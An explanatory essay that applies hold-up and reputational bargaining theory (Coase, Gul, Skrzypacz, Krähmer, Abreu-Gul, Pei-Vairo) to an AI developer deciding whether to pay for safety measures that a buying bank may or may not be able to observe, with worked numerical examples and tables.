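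To see why, suppose at first that a fixed 60 percent of developers have the measure and that the bank can make a new offer every week. The bank would like to start low and raise its price only after a refusal. But a developer with the measure expects a better offer and loses almost nothing by waiting a week, so it refuses the low price too. The bank then does best to offer about 0.8 at once. Economists call this the Coase conjecture, after Ronald Coase, who made the argument about a monopolist selling durable goods. *Bargaining under Asymmetric Information and the Hold-up Problem* (Skrzypacz 2004) states the version in which the buyer makes the offers and the price moves almost immediately to the highest cost the seller might have, as long as the buyer's value is higher still.

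When developers can choose whether to adopt the measure, more of them do, because at a price of 0.8 it earns them 0.6 and costs 0.35. Adoption can't reach 100 percent, because the bank would then know that the cost was 0.2 and never offer more. But as adoption approaches 100 percent, the bank becomes so confident of a low cost that a refusal barely changes its estimate, and it raises its offers slowly. Adoption settles at the level where this slow rise leaves the developer just enough to pay for the measure.

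In the running example, a developer with the measure must make 0.35 on the sale, so the bank's opening offer has to average 0.55. Each later offer must be just high enough to make up for the wait. If *k* rounds of *d* years each remain before the bank offers 0.8, the price is 0.2 + 0.6e^(−*rkd*), where *r* is the discount rate. With a discount rate of 10 percent and one offer a year, the bank opens at 0.53 or 0.56 and then raises its offer to 0.60, 0.64, 0.69, 0.74 and finally 0.80. Most developers have the measure and accept an early offer. The few without it wait more than five years for a price that only covers their cost.

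| How often the bank makes an offer | Adoption probability | Total gain |
|---|---|---|
| Once only | 25% | 0.20 |
| Every five years | 52% | 0.28 |
| Every year | 92% | 0.38 |
| Every quarter | Over 99.9% | 0.44 |
| Best possible outcome | 100% | 0.45 |

Offers don't need to be very frequent for this to work. Adoption depends on how much a developer loses by waiting for the next offer. At a 10 percent discount rate, waiting a year costs it less than a tenth of its profit, so adoption is above 90 percent even with one offer a year.

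The developer gains nothing from this. Skrzypacz notes that the investor in Gul's model makes zero profit on average, because the price only repays its spending. The bank gets almost all of the 0.45. If it could see the measure, it would get only 0.2, because the developer would skip the measure. A buyer who makes all the offers is therefore better off if it can't inspect the developer's cost savings.

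### What the result depends on

Gul's result depends on the buyer being unable to stop itself from raising its offer. If the bank has to choose a supplier by Friday and has time for only one offer, adoption falls back to 25 percent. Some buyers also refuse to revise their offers even when they have time, to seem obstinate, and this can bring underinvestment back. The result also assumes that only the bank makes offers, but Pei and Vairo consider it more realistic for both sides to have some bargaining power.

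The spending must also stay hidden. In Skrzypacz's example, the other side can observe an investment once it passes a certain size. If that size is below the efficient level, the investor will not invest efficiently. He also compares a technology that is easy to hide with one where the other side can tell whether the investor has spent anything. The investor would never choose the second, even if it were much more efficient. This gives an AI developer a reason to prefer internal monitoring to an equally useful measure that customers would notice, such as moving to a more secure data centre.

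Skrzypacz's model covers a case between visible and hidden investment, in which the buyer sees what the seller invests in but only the seller learns how much its costs have fallen. This can easily happen with AI, since a developer may announce a new safety programme without revealing how many incidents it prevented. The developer may then prefer a programme with less predictable results.

Suppose a thorough programme and a patchy one each cost 0.1. The thorough one lowers the cost of serving the bank to between 0.1 and 0.3, with an average of 0.2. The patchy one lowers it to between 0.1 and 0.7, with an average of 0.4. If the bank revises its offers quickly, it pays about the developer's highest possible cost, which is 0.3 with the thorough programme and 0.7 with the patchy one.

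| | Thorough programme | Patchy programme |
|---|---|---|
| Price | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Average cost of serving the bank | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Cost of the programme | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Developer's profit | 0 | 0.2 |
| Total gain | 0.7 | 0.5 |

The developer chooses the patchy programme, although it lowers the total gain by 0.2. If both programmes had the same range of possible costs, the price would also be the same, and the developer would choose the one with the lower average cost.

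In all these examples the bank knows a deal is worthwhile, because even the highest possible cost is below the bank's value of 1. A developer that might face large damages could have a cost above 1. Skrzypacz finds that investment can still be efficient in that case. But the bargaining also has many other equilibria, some with long delays, and the seller doesn't invest efficiently if it expects one of those.

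Hiding the savings may also do harm when the two sides expect to keep dealing with each other. According to *Investing in a Relationship*, returns that the other party can't observe are easier for an investor to keep, but harder to use to strengthen that party's incentives.

### Safety work that may or may not succeed

So far, the developer has either bought the measure or skipped it. The results of research into a new monitoring method are less certain, and the developer can choose how hard to try. Krähmer's main contribution is to let the investor choose any probability distribution over the results, at a cost.

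In the running example, let *f* be the chance that the research succeeds and lowers the developer's cost from 0.8 to 0.2. Suppose achieving this chance costs 0.35*f* + ½*κf*². If *κ* (kappa) is zero, each extra percentage point costs the same, as in the original game. If *κ* is positive, each point costs more than the last, for instance because the developer tries its best ideas first. Economists call such costs strictly convex.

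The bank again makes one offer and can't see *f* or whether the research has succeeded. It is still indifferent between offering 0.2 and 0.8 when the chance of a low cost is 0.25. But it now has to make the pooling offer often enough to cover the cost of the last and most expensive point of effort, so 0.6*q* must equal 0.35 + 0.25*κ*. The earlier points cost less, and the developer keeps the difference. Its profit is ½*κ*(0.25)², or *κ*/32, if *κ* is at most 1.

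| *κ* | Best chance of success | Chance in equilibrium | Best total gain | Total gain in equilibrium | Developer's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.450 | 0.200 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.263 | 0.216 | 0.016 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.231 | 0.231 | 0.031 |
| 2 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.216 | 0.216 | 0.016 |

The developer's profit rises at first as research becomes more expensive. The higher cost makes the developer less tempted to invest a lot in secret, so the bank has less reason to try a low offer. Once *κ* reaches 1, the bank always offers 0.8, no deal fails, and the developer invests exactly the right amount.

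Hold-up disappears at *κ* = 1 partly because less safety work is worth doing. The best possible gain falls from 0.45 to 0.231, while the equilibrium gain rises only from 0.2 to 0.231. For a well-understood measure that a developer can buy, *κ* is close to zero and the gain from hiding is small.

Krähmer proves that strictly convex costs leave the investor (here, the developer) a positive profit even when there are more than two possible results. If a small chance of a large saving costs less to produce than a reliable, moderate saving of the same average size, investment is fully efficient once costs are convex enough. If the reliable saving is cheaper, the developer underinvests whenever investing is worthwhile at all. It would like to aim for one predictable cost, but the bank could then work out that cost and offer exactly that much.

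Krähmer suggests that long shots are relatively cheap in young, innovative markets, while reliable improvements are relatively cheap in mature ones. By that reasoning, hold-up should do less harm to experimental safety research than to routine work such as fixing known faults. Nobody appears to have measured which pattern AI developers' costs follow.

The effect of convex costs reverses if the other side can commit to its terms before the investment. *Optimal monopoly regulation with flexible investments* (Krähmer, 2025) studies a regulator that commits in this way to terms for a firm whose cost-cutting it can't see. If each extra unit of effort costs the same, the regulator can achieve the best outcome. In the running example, a bank that committed in advance to a price just above 0.55 would also achieve this, because the developer would adopt the measure and just cover its costs. With strictly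 convex costs, the firm again earns a profit on its cheaper early efforts. But the regulator has to pay for that profit, and it accepts some inefficiency in investment or production to pay less.

### Measures that benefit the bank or outsiders

Hiding has the opposite effect on a buyer-benefit measure. Take the earlier measure that costs 0.35 and raises the bank's value from 1 to 1.6. If the bank can't see whether the developer has taken the measure, the most it will pay depends on how likely it thinks that is. A developer that has done the work gets the same price as one that hasn't, so it ends up 0.35 worse off. The developer therefore skips the measure, the bank expects this, and they trade as though the measure didn't exist.

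Pei and Vairo make the same contrast. A seller has no incentive to make a hidden investment that raises the buyer's value, but has some incentive if the buyer can see it. If the investment lowers the seller's own cost instead, the seller has a stronger incentive when the investment is hidden.

The bank can't use hard bargaining to find out whether the developer took the buyer-benefit measure, either. Hard bargaining can reveal something about a developer's costs, because a developer with low costs can accept offers that one with high costs must refuse. But serving the bank costs 0.8 with or without the measure, so the same prices are worth accepting to a careful developer and a careless one. The careless developer can also make any claim about its model that the careful one can.

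A contract signed before the investment may not fully solve underinvestment. *Contractual solutions to hold-up problems with quality uncertainty and unobservable investments* considers a seller whose investment in quality is hidden from the buyer and who alone learns how good the product turned out. Even if both sides start with the same information and can write a complete contract, they may be unable to reach the best outcome. The developer's prospects improve if the bank can learn the quality through use and buy again.

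A measure that protects only third parties earns the developer nothing in the bargain, whether or not the bank can see it. Suppose the measure costs 0.35 and spares strangers 0.6 of harm. The bank's value is still 1 and the developer's cost is still 0.8, so the price does not change. This assumes that the bank doesn't care about the strangers and that neither side is liable to them. A regulator bargaining on the strangers' behalf could offer the developer easier terms for a measure it can see, but not for a hidden one.

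The table shows the developer's gain from each measure before subtracting its cost. Each measure costs 0.35 and is worth 0.6 to whoever benefits.

| | Visible, even split | Visible, bank makes the offers | Hidden, bank makes the offers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own-cost measure | 0.30 | 0 | 0.35 on average |
| Buyer-benefit measure | 0.30 | 0 | 0 |
| Third-party measure | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The figure of 0.35 for a hidden own-cost measure is the same whether the bank makes a single final offer or keeps revising its offers. It equals the measure's cost, and would be 0.5 if the measure cost 0.5, because the bank adjusts its offers until the developer just breaks even.

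When one piece of work has several benefits, the developer would like the bank to see only some of them. Suppose safety training reduces wrong answers to the bank's customers and also halves the developer's repair bill. The developer would want to prove the first effect to the bank and keep quiet about the second.

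## Bargaining by refusing to move

Hiding the safety measure protects the developer only if the bank raises its offer after each refusal. A bank with a reputation for stubbornness might do better by never raising it, and the developer can be stubborn too. The contest is easiest to follow when the bank knows the developer's cost, so suppose it does.

Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, treated bargaining as tactical, with each party considering the expectations its actions create. Economists later built mathematical models of one of those tactics, refusing to move. Abreu and Gul (2000), in *Bargaining and Reputation*, assume that a few bargainers are commitment types from the start. In Kambe (1994), *Bargaining with Imperfect Commitment*, a bargainer can name any price, but may then become attached to it and unable to accept anything worse. The two models lead to much the same result.

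Suppose the developer has paid for the safety measure, so serving the bank costs it 0.2. The bank offers 0.5 and the developer demands 0.8. Each then waits until one accepts the other's price. Each side has a small chance of being a commitment type, which never changes its price, and ordinary bargainers would like to be mistaken for one.

Offering a compromise weakens the side that proposes it. If the bank raised its offer to 0.6, the developer would know that the bank was not a commitment type, while the bank would still be unsure about the developer. Abreu and Gul show that when both sides can make offers often, the side that reveals itself gets almost nothing beyond what the other's original demand would have left it. The reasoning is close to that of the Coase conjecture, because the developer would wait for the next offer. An ordinary bargainer therefore only has to decide when to give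 in.

### How fast each side gives in

Neither side can plan to give in on a date the other can predict. If the bank knew that an ordinary developer would give in next Monday, the bank would never give in the day before. In equilibrium, each side therefore gives in at a random moment. Its concession rate is the chance per year that it gives in, given that it hasn't already.

The bank would gain 1 − 0.8 = 0.2 by accepting the developer's price today. If it waits a short time *dt* instead, it loses *r* × 0.2 × *dt* to discounting, but the developer might give in first, which would lower the price by 0.3. If the developer's concession rate is *λ*, that chance is worth *λ* × 0.3 × *dt*. The loss and the expected gain are equal when *λ* = 0.2*r*/0.3, or about 0.67*r*. At a higher rate the bank would certainly wait, and at a lower rate it would give in immediately.

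The same calculation for the developer gives the bank's rate. Accepting 0.5 today would earn the developer 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3, and holding out could earn it 0.3 more. The bank must therefore give in at a rate of 0.3*r*/0.3 = *r*. With *pb* for the bank's offer and *ps* for the developer's demand, the general formulas are:

Developer's concession rate = *r*(1 − *ps*)/(*ps* − *pb*)

Bank's concession rate = *r*(*pb* − cost)/(*ps* − *pb*)

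The rate at which each side gives in depends on how much the other side loses by waiting. When the developer demands more, the bank has less to gain from accepting, so it loses less by waiting. Even a small chance that the developer will give in is then enough to keep the bank waiting. A developer that demands more therefore gives in at a slower rate, which weakens its bargaining position.

### Why the slower side gives in at once

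The longer each side goes without conceding, the more it looks like a commitment type, because some ordinary bargainers would have conceded by then. If a side starts with a probability *z* of being a commitment type and concedes at rate *λ*, the other side's belief that it is one grows to *z*e^(*λt*) after *t* years. This belief reaches certainty after ln(1/*z*)/*λ* years, when every ordinary bargainer on that side would have conceded.

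With *z* at 1 percent for both sides and a discount rate of 10 percent, this would take 46 years for the bank and 69 years for the developer. But Abreu and Gul prove that both beliefs must reach certainty at the same moment. If the belief about the bank reached certainty first, an ordinary developer would know that waiting was hopeless and would give in at once. An ordinary bank would foresee this and stop giving in shortly before, so the belief could not reach certainty at that moment.

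In equilibrium, the developer makes up the difference by giving in immediately with a probability of 78 percent. If it doesn't give in then, the probability that it is a commitment type is 4.6 percent. That probability takes another 46 years of holding out to reach 100 percent, the same time as for the bank. Most of the remaining talks end much sooner, after about six years on average.

The rarer commitment types are, the longer both beliefs take to reach certainty and the wider the gap between those two times. The side with the lower rate must then give in at the start with a higher probability, and that probability approaches 100 percent as *z* approaches zero. Here are the results when the bank offers 0.5 and the developer chooses among four demands.

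| Developer's demand | Developer's rate | Bank's rate | Who may give in at once | Probability if *z* is 1% | Probability if *z* is one in a million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.67*r* | 1.00*r* | Developer | 78% | 99% |
| 0.70 | 1.50*r* | 1.50*r* | Neither | 0% | 0% |
| 0.69 | 1.63*r* | 1.58*r* | Bank | 14% | 36% |
| 0.65 | 2.33*r* | 2.00*r* | Bank | 48% | 86% |

At a demand of 0.7 the two rates are equal, and any lower demand puts the bank in the weaker position. But just below 0.7, commitment types must be extraordinarily rare for the bank to be almost certain to give in at once. Even if only one bargainer in a million is a commitment type, the bank gives in at once to a demand of 0.69 only about a third of the time. The theory predicts immediate agreement only in the limit as commitment types become vanishingly rare, so real negotiations could differ considerably from that prediction.

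### How this leads to the even-split price

Suppose commitment types are so rare that the side with the lower rate always gives in immediately. The developer can then answer any low offer with the highest demand that still leaves the bank with the lower rate. The two rates are equal when 1 − *ps* = *pb* − cost, so in Pei and Vairo's version of the game the developer can get almost 1 + cost − *pb*. With a cost of 0.2, that is 1.2 minus the bank's offer. If the bank's offer is already higher than that, the developer accepts it.

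| Bank's offer | Developer's best reply | Price | Bank's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | Demand just under 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 0.4 | Demand just under 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 0.5 | Demand just under 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| 0.6 | Accept | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 0.7 | Accept | 0.7 | 0.3 |

The bank does best by offering 0.6, the even-split price, which the developer accepts immediately. A lower offer backfires because the developer gives up less by refusing it. The bank then gives in at a slower rate, and its reputation for obstinacy takes longer to build.

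Without the safety measure, the same reasoning gives the even-split price of 0.9. So when the bank can see the cost, letting both sides be stubborn does not change the hold-up problem, and the developer still skips the measure.

Reputational bargaining does support the even split better than Rubinstein's model, where the split depends on small details of procedure. If the developer always took two minutes to make a counteroffer and the bank took one, the developer would get only a third of the surplus, even though nobody cares about a minute's delay. In Abreu and Gul's model, such details don't matter as long as both sides can make offers frequently. Pei (2023), in *Lecture 7*, adds that commitment types must be rare, about equally likely on both sides, and varied enough that a bargainer can find one to imitate for nearly any demand.

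Patience still affects how the surplus is split. The published version of Kambe's paper, *Bargaining with imperfect commitment* (1999), finds that a bargainer has more power if it is more patient or more likely to be stubborn. In Abreu and Gul's limit, the two sides share the surplus in inverse proportion to their discount rates. A developer that is short of cash and discounts at 10 percent, facing a bank that discounts at 5 percent, gets a third of the surplus, so it gains only 0.2 from the safety measure instead of 0.3. The measure is worth buying only if the developer gets at least 58 percent, which would require a bank whose discount rate was at least 1.4 times the developer's.

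### When the two sides get stuck

Immediate agreement depends on the bargainers having many possible demands to choose from. Suppose every obstinate bank offers 0.5, every obstinate developer demands 0.7, and ordinary bargainers copy them. Then neither side has a reason to give in first, however rare the obstinate bargainers are. If they are very rare, the talks last a little over three years on average at a discount rate of 10 percent. Each side expects to gain only 0.3, the same as if it had given in on the first day, so delay destroys 0.2 of the 0.8 surplus.

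Olivier Compte and Philippe Jehiel found a lasting loss of this kind in a symmetric model in 1995. Abreu and Gul reply that the loss depends on an exact tie. If the obstinate developers demanded 0.69 or 0.71 instead, the delay would disappear as commitment types became rarer. They are right in the limit, but the figures for a demand of 0.69 show that a near-tie resolves slowly when commitment types are merely uncommon.

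Two sides never reach a deal if both are committed to prices that don't overlap. This happens in 1 percent of negotiations if each side has a 10 percent chance of being committed, and in 25 percent if each has a 50 percent chance.

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic looks more like this case than like the quick settlement the theory predicts when commitment types are rare. Both sides may have been truly committed, or each may have been an ordinary bargainer hoping the other would give in. An outside observer could not tell these possibilities apart until one side yielded.

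### Obstinate bargainers in the laboratory

Embrey, Fréchette and Lehrer (2015), in *Bargaining and Reputation*, tested Abreu and Gul's model in laboratory experiments by introducing obstinate types and observing how the other participants responded. Participants copied the obstinate types' demands, as the theory predicts, but some instead opened by asking only for what an obstinate opponent would leave them. The equivalent in the bank's case would be a developer that expects a stubborn offer of 0.5 and asks for 0.5 from the beginning.

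The theory's quantitative predictions were less accurate. Participants made aggressive demands more often than the model predicts, and their conflicts lasted longer. This is a reason to doubt that real bargainers would settle on the even-split price as quickly as the theory suggests, even when both know the developer's cost.

Embrey and colleagues supplied the obstinate types themselves, so the experiment can show how people respond to them but not how common they are in business. Some of the participants' stubbornness, such as holding out for half, may also come from anger at unfair offers.

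Outside the laboratory, Ekmekci and Zhang (2024) report in *Reputational Bargaining with External Resolution Opportunities* that 97 percent of civil lawsuits end before trial and 95 percent of National Hockey League salary arbitration cases end before their hearings. These figures fit a theory in which one side eventually gives in, but they also fit the simpler explanation that trials are expensive. They don't measure how much time the parties lost before their disputes ended.

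### What makes a refusal believable

The likelihood of being a commitment type matters as much as the concession rate. With the bank's offer at 0.5 and the developer's demand at 0.8, the developer is the weaker side if both have a 1 percent chance of being committed. But if the bank thinks the developer's chance is above 4.6 percent, the bank becomes the weaker side and may give in at once. When only one side can plausibly be a commitment type, that side gets almost everything it demands. A developer or a customer therefore has good reason to find ways to commit itself to its demand.

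One way to commit to a position is to publish a policy. A developer that has publicly promised never to allow certain uses of its model would embarrass itself by allowing them for one customer, and might lose staff or other buyers. But a company can rewrite its policies, so the promise makes giving in costly, not impossible. Dutta (2023) studies bargainers who face a cost of conceding and finds that, in equilibria with delay, demands change gradually. In Abreu and Gul's model, by contrast, a bargainer keeps its position unchanged and then gives it up.

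Government agencies can point to budget rules to justify refusing to move. An official authorized to spend 0.5 can't agree to 0.6, however good the argument. The developer still has to judge whether the official could ask for a larger budget. If agencies have often found extra money, the rule adds little to their reputation for obstinacy.

A developer with many similar deals may have to give every customer the discount it gives one. Suppose it would earn 0.4 by selling to the bank at 0.6, but five other customers would learn of the price and each demand 0.1 off their own. The developer would then lose 0.5 on those other deals, so it would rather lose the sale to the bank. A contract that promises a customer the lowest price given to anyone has the same effect. The bank has a similar reason to refuse a higher price if it buys from many suppliers who tell each other what it pays.

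The right to go to court can also support a claim, but it doesn't always strengthen the party that has it. In Ekmekci and Zhang's model, some parties have a justified claim and, whenever they can, issue an ultimatum that the other side must accept or let a court decide. A party that could issue an ultimatum but doesn't therefore looks less justified. If justified claims are very rare, chances to issue an ultimatum can't help the party that has them, and frequent ones hurt it. For example, if both sides discount at 10 percent and only the developer can threaten to go to court, about once every five years, its share of the surplus would fall from a half to a third, and its gain from the safety measure from 0.3 to 0.2.

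A bargainer that can't move may be better for safety than one that only pretends it can't. Suppose a law caps an agency's price at 0.6, and the developer knows this before it decides whether to pay for the measure. Without the measure, it can't serve the agency at a profit and earns nothing. With the measure, it earns 0.6 − 0.2 − 0.35 = 0.05, so it pays for the measure. Any cap between 0.55 and 0.8 would have the same effect. An ordinary agency that settles on the even split also pays 0.6 for a system with the measure, but it would pay 0.9 for one without. The developer skips the measure because of that higher price.

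## Why hidden cost-saving safety work still falls short

When the bank knows the developer's cost, two stubborn sides settle on the even-split price. Pei and Vairo study the case where the safety measure is hidden and either side may still refuse to compromise. In their model, stubbornness can undo the benefit of hiding the measure, but only when the savings from the measure are large relative to the deal's value without it.

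Pei and Vairo's paper has circulated since 2022. They revised it in March 2025, and Pei (2026) still lists it as a working paper in his CV.

### How the bargaining goes

The developer first decides whether to pay for the measure, without the bank seeing the choice. The bank then names a price, and the developer either accepts it or demands more. If the developer demands more, each side waits for the other to concede, as in Abreu and Gul's model. Pei and Vairo assume that commitment types exist for nearly every price, including developers who demand the bank's entire value of 1.

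The bank has to choose between a high pooling offer and a low screening offer. When it could make only one final offer, a pooling offer of 0.8 was enough. Now the developer can hold out too, so a pooling offer has to be 0.9, the even-split price without the measure.

A developer with the measure benefits because the bank can't tell which developers have it. Suppose the bank offered only 0.85 and every developer demanded 0.94. Developers with the measure lose more by waiting, so they would give in first, and after a while nearly all the developers still holding out would be high-cost or committed. When commitment types are rare, this later period takes up most of the possible waiting time, so the high cost determines which side is weaker. In this example the bank is weaker, so it would have to give in and pay 0.94.

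The screening offer can be anything above 0.2 and no higher than 0.8.

### Why a low offer leads to delay

If the bank offers 0.6, a developer with the measure can't do better than accept, because 0.6 is already its even-split price. A developer without the measure would lose 0.2 by accepting, so it never will. It demands as much as it can, because the usual drawback of a high demand, a slower concession rate, doesn't matter to a developer that will never give in.

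Pei and Vairo prove that a developer without the measure demands the full 1. Suppose it demanded 0.95. Some developers with the measure would then have to demand higher prices, such as 0.97. If none did, the bank would assume that anyone demanding 0.97 would never give in, and it would accept at once to get the remaining 0.03. Every developer without the measure would then switch from 0.95 to 0.97.

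But the developer with the measure can't be the one that prefers the higher demand. A higher demand brings a longer wait, and moving from 0.95 to 0.97 raises this developer's profit only from 0.75 to 0.77, so it would make the change only if the extra waiting cost it less than 3 percent of its profit. The developer without the measure would accept a loss of almost 12 percent, because its profit rises from 0.15 to 0.17. So if the first developer gains from the higher demand, the second does too and wouldn't have stayed at 0.95. The same argument rules out every demand below 1.

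At a demand of exactly 1, the bank gains nothing by accepting, so it has no reason to hurry, even when it is sure that the developer will never give in. It also has no reason to hold out forever. How long it waits depends on what keeps developers from changing their demands.

Developers with the measure could also demand 1 and make 0.8 on the sale instead of 0.4, so waiting must destroy at least half of the value to deter them. It can't destroy more than half, because a developer without the measure could then do better by demanding slightly less than 1. Some developers with the measure also make such demands, but only if they expect to earn about 0.4, half of what an immediate sale at that price would bring. A developer without the measure that made the same demand would wait equally long and also keep about half of its profit, so demanding 1 must be worth at least as much to it.

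So a developer that lacks the measure and receives the low offer loses half of its 0.2 surplus to delay. The model determines the share lost, not how many years the delay lasts. At a discount rate of 10 percent, a wait of fixed length would have to last almost seven years to cause this loss, and a bank and a developer would be unlikely to negotiate that long over an AI system that newer ones will soon replace. But one year of stalemate would be enough if the gains from a deal halve every year because the system is ageing. An even chance that the talks collapse for good would also cause the same loss.

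### When a low offer pays the bank

The bank earns 0.1 for certain from the high offer of 0.9. From the low offer of 0.6, it earns 0.4 if the developer has the measure and nothing if the developer lacks it, because a developer without the measure eventually gets a price of 1. The bank therefore prefers the low offer if more than a quarter of developers have the measure.

If the saving is smaller, the low offer may never be more profitable for the bank than the high one. Suppose the measure lowers the developer's cost only from 0.8 to 0.74. If the bank offers 0.8, the highest screening offer, a developer with the measure can demand almost 0.94 and the bank will accept at once. The bank would do better by offering 0.9 to everyone. In general, the bank earns at most the saving from its best low offer, and half the surplus available without the measure from the high offer. Screening can therefore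 be more profitable only if the saving is larger than that half, which is 0.1 in the example.

Pei and Vairo also solve the bargaining when a fixed share of developers has low costs, and the results suggest that partial progress can do harm. In the example, if 20 percent of developers have the measure, the bank offers 0.9 and nobody waits. The average total gain, after paying for the measures, is 0.25. If the share rises to 30 percent, the bank switches to 0.6, and the remaining 70 percent of developers each lose 0.1 to delay. The total gain falls to about 0.21, although more developers have a worthwhile measure. At 90 percent it is about 0.42, because few developers lose from delay.

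### The main theorem

Let *H* be the developer's cost without the measure, *L* its cost with the measure, and *c* the price of the measure. The measure saves *H* − *L*, and a deal without it yields a surplus of 1 − *H*. Pei and Vairo's theorem applies in the limit where commitment types are very rare and their demands are closely spaced.

- If *H* − *L* is at most (1 − *H*)/2, developers almost always adopt the measure when *c* is below *H* − *L*, and almost never when it is above.
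- If *H* − *L* exceeds (1 − *H*)/2, there is a range of prices between (*H* − *L*)/2 and *H* − *L* for which an equilibrium with underadoption and delay exists.
- If (1 + *L*)/2 is below *H*, every equilibrium has underadoption and delay whenever *c* lies between (*H* − *L*)/2 and *H* − *L*. The adoption probability is then close to (1 − *H*)/(1 − *L*).

Underadoption does not occur if the saving is at most half the surplus available without the measure, even when the measure saves barely more than it costs. It becomes possible once the saving exceeds half that surplus. Once the saving exceeds the whole surplus, underadoption is certain for any measure that costs between half of what it saves and all of it. The saving exceeds the whole surplus exactly when the even-split price for a developer with the measure, (1 + *L*)/2, is below the cost of a developer without it.

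In this model, underadoption and costly delay always occur together, which is not the case when the bank can see the measure. If developers with and without the measure both sold immediately, they would have to sell at the same price. A developer with the measure would then keep everything it saved, so it would buy any worthwhile measure.

Small savings raise a puzzle. Suppose the measure that lowers the cost from 0.8 to 0.74 itself costs 0.035. For any fixed share of developers with the measure, the bank offers 0.9 once commitment types are rare enough, and at that price every developer would adopt it. But if the bank were sure of the low cost, it would offer only 0.87. A developer would then keep half of the 0.06 saving, which is less than the measure costs.

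Pei and Vairo resolve this by letting the share of developers without the measure shrink along with the share of commitment types. The bank offers about 0.87, and the few developers that skipped the measure demand more and wait. The wait makes skipping no more profitable than adopting, and these developers are so few that their losses hardly affect the total. A developer without the measure would eventually accept 0.87 because it is above 0.8. With the larger saving, the bank would offer 0.6, which that developer would never accept.

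### The running example worked through

In the running example, *H* is 0.8, *L* is 0.2 and *c* is 0.35. Underadoption is certain because the saving of 0.6 exceeds the 0.2 surplus available without the measure, and the price *c* lies between 0.3 and 0.6.

If every developer adopted the measure, the bank would offer 0.6, and each developer would get 0.6 − 0.2 − 0.35 = 0.05. A developer that skipped the measure and demanded almost everything would get about 0.1, even after the delay. If no developer adopted the measure, the bank would offer 0.9, and a developer that bought it would make 0.35 instead of 0.1. Neither outcome is stable, so in equilibrium both sides play mixed strategies.

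The developer must adopt the measure with probability 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 to leave the bank indifferent between its two offers. The bank must in turn leave the developer indifferent about adopting the measure. Before its price of 0.35 is subtracted, the measure adds 0.6 to the developer's profit when the bank offers 0.9, and 0.3 when the bank makes the low offer. If the bank offers 0.9 with probability *q*, the average gain is 0.3 + 0.3*q*, which equals the price when *q* is one sixth. The bank therefore makes the low offer five times in six.

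| | Bank offers 0.9 (one time in six) | Bank offers 0.6 (five times in six) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer with the measure, after paying for it | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Developer without the measure | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Bank, on average over both kinds of developer | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The total gain is 0.2, the same as without the measure, and the bank and the developer each get half. The measure's average benefit of 0.0625 is again lost, this time to delay, which reduces the gain by 0.1 in the five eighths of cases where a developer without the measure receives the low offer.

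Adoption was also 25 percent when the bank could make only one final offer. Letting the developer hold out halves what the bank earns from each kind of offer, so the bank is still indifferent between them at the same adoption rate. The developer now earns 0.1 instead of nothing, but the total gain is no higher. Each side would also earn 0.1 if the bank could see the measure, so neither side gains or loses from secrecy in this example.

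Making the measure slightly cheaper doesn't help while its price stays between 0.3 and 0.6, because adoption remains at 25 percent and the total gain at 0.2. As the price falls from 0.55 to 0.35, the bank's chance of making the low offer rises from one in six to five in six, and the added delay cancels out what developers save on the measure. Once the price drops below 0.3, adoption rises to nearly 100 percent. A subsidy of 0.04 would achieve almost nothing, but one of 0.06 would bring the total gain close to the best possible 0.45, not counting the subsidy as a gain. With a single final offer, no subsidy of this kind would have raised adoption.

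### Better measures, adopted less often

In other theories of hold-up, the incentive to invest usually depends on the ratio of what an investment saves to what it costs. In Pei and Vairo's model, the absolute size of the saving matters too. A measure that saves 0.06 and costs 0.035 has the same ratio as one that saves 0.6 and costs 0.35, but nearly all developers adopt the smaller measure and only a quarter adopt the larger one.

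Improving a measure can therefore make developers less likely to buy it. The next table keeps the measure's price at 0.35 and the cost without it at 0.8, and varies only how much the measure lowers that cost.

| Cost with the measure | Saving | Adoption probability | How often the bank makes the low offer | Total gain | Best possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.30 | 0% | Never | 0.20 | 0.20 |
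| 0.40 | 0.40 | 33% | 25% | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 0.30 | 0.50 | 29% | 60% | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| 0.20 | 0.60 | 25% | 83% | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| 0.05 | 0.75 | Nearly 100% | Nearly always | 0.60 | 0.60 |

At a cost of 0.5, the measure isn't worth buying. As the measure improves and the cost falls, the bank gains more from making the low offer to developers that have it, so it will make that offer even when a smaller share of developers have the measure. Between costs of 0.4 and 0.2, delay cancels the entire benefit of the improvement. Adoption falls to about 22 percent as the cost approaches 0.1. It then jumps to nearly 100 percent because half of the saving now covers the measure's price of 0.35, so the developer buys it even though it expects the bank to make the low offer.

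A better measure can therefore lower adoption only over a limited range, and lower adoption does not necessarily mean less protection. Developers save an average of 0.133 through the measure at a cost of 0.4 and 0.15 at a cost of 0.2, even though fewer of them adopt it at the lower cost.

### How much depends on the assumptions

When the cost saving is between half and all of the surplus available without the measure, the theory allows more than one outcome. Suppose the measure costs 0.12 and lowers the cost from 0.8 to 0.65. In one equilibrium, two thirds of developers adopt it, and those without it often face delays. In another, nearly all adopt it. The total gain is about 0.21 in the first and 0.23 in the second. The developer earns about 0.11 in the first but only 0.055 in the second, because in the first the bank sometimes offers 0.9. The theory does not determine which equilibrium the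 two sides would play.

In the October 2023 version of their paper, Pei and Vairo claim that for savings in this range, the opportunity to adopt the measure can lower the total gain. They leave this claim out of the April 2024 version, and the payoffs in their proofs don't support it. The total of 0.21 is slightly more than the 0.2 that the two sides would share if the measure didn't exist. For larger savings, they say in the earlier version that the opportunity adds nothing to the total, which agrees with the running example.

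The model lets the bank name its price first. This fits a company that quotes a price to its suppliers, but AI developers often send a proposal or publish a price list before talking to a customer. A developer's opening price could reveal something about its costs, and what the bank would infer from an unexpected price affects the result. Pei and Vairo say this makes the game intractable, but they report that simultaneous opening offers lead to similar conclusions. If the two sides can choose who goes first, one equilibrium matches the original model, though others exist.

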